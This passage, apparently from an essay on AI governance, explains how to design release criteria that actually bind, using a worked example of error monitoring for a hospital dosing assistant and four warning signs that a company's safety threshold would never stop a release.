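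A good trigger takes effect before many people get hurt. If the dosing assistant's error rate doubled, injuries might rise from one a year to two, and the hospital could take years to tell the increase from chance. But at 100,000 requests a day and 5.5 errors per 100,000, a pharmacist who catches 95% of errors should find about 37 a week, and a doubling would raise this to about 73. The hospital could therefore stop and investigate if the pharmacist found more than 55 in a week, which would seldom happen by chance. It would also need to keep planting errors to measure how many the pharmacist catches, because a tired pharmacist finds fewer, which lowers the weekly count even if the assistant makes just as many.

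If the assessment of the last model was sound, a developer can save work by assessing only what has changed since then. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Anthropic's alignment risk update for Mythos 5.2 as a "delta", meaning a change from an earlier assessment. But small increases in risk can add up, so the developer should compare the total risk with the original limit from time to time.

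### Signs that a criterion does not bind

A company can follow all these steps and still have a criterion that would never stop a release. Outsiders can look for four signs:

- The company sets the criterion after it has the results. OpenAI left itself open to this doubt over Astra's safeguards, though not over the capability threshold.
- The criterion has no number or test attached. A promise to keep risk "low" is hard to break. So is a promise to develop safeguards later, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found to be common.
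- The company loosens the criterion when a model reaches it. A revision can also correct a mistake or make a limit stricter. Anthropic's August report lists updated thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, and a list alone doesn't show which way they moved. A company could settle such doubts by judging the same model under both the old wording and the new.
- No named person can refuse. In the same assessment, the median company scored 0% for having an executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve scored 0% for involving internal auditors. Anthropic did best on the first measure, with 75%. But a title is not enough if the chief executive can overrule the officer without recording why.
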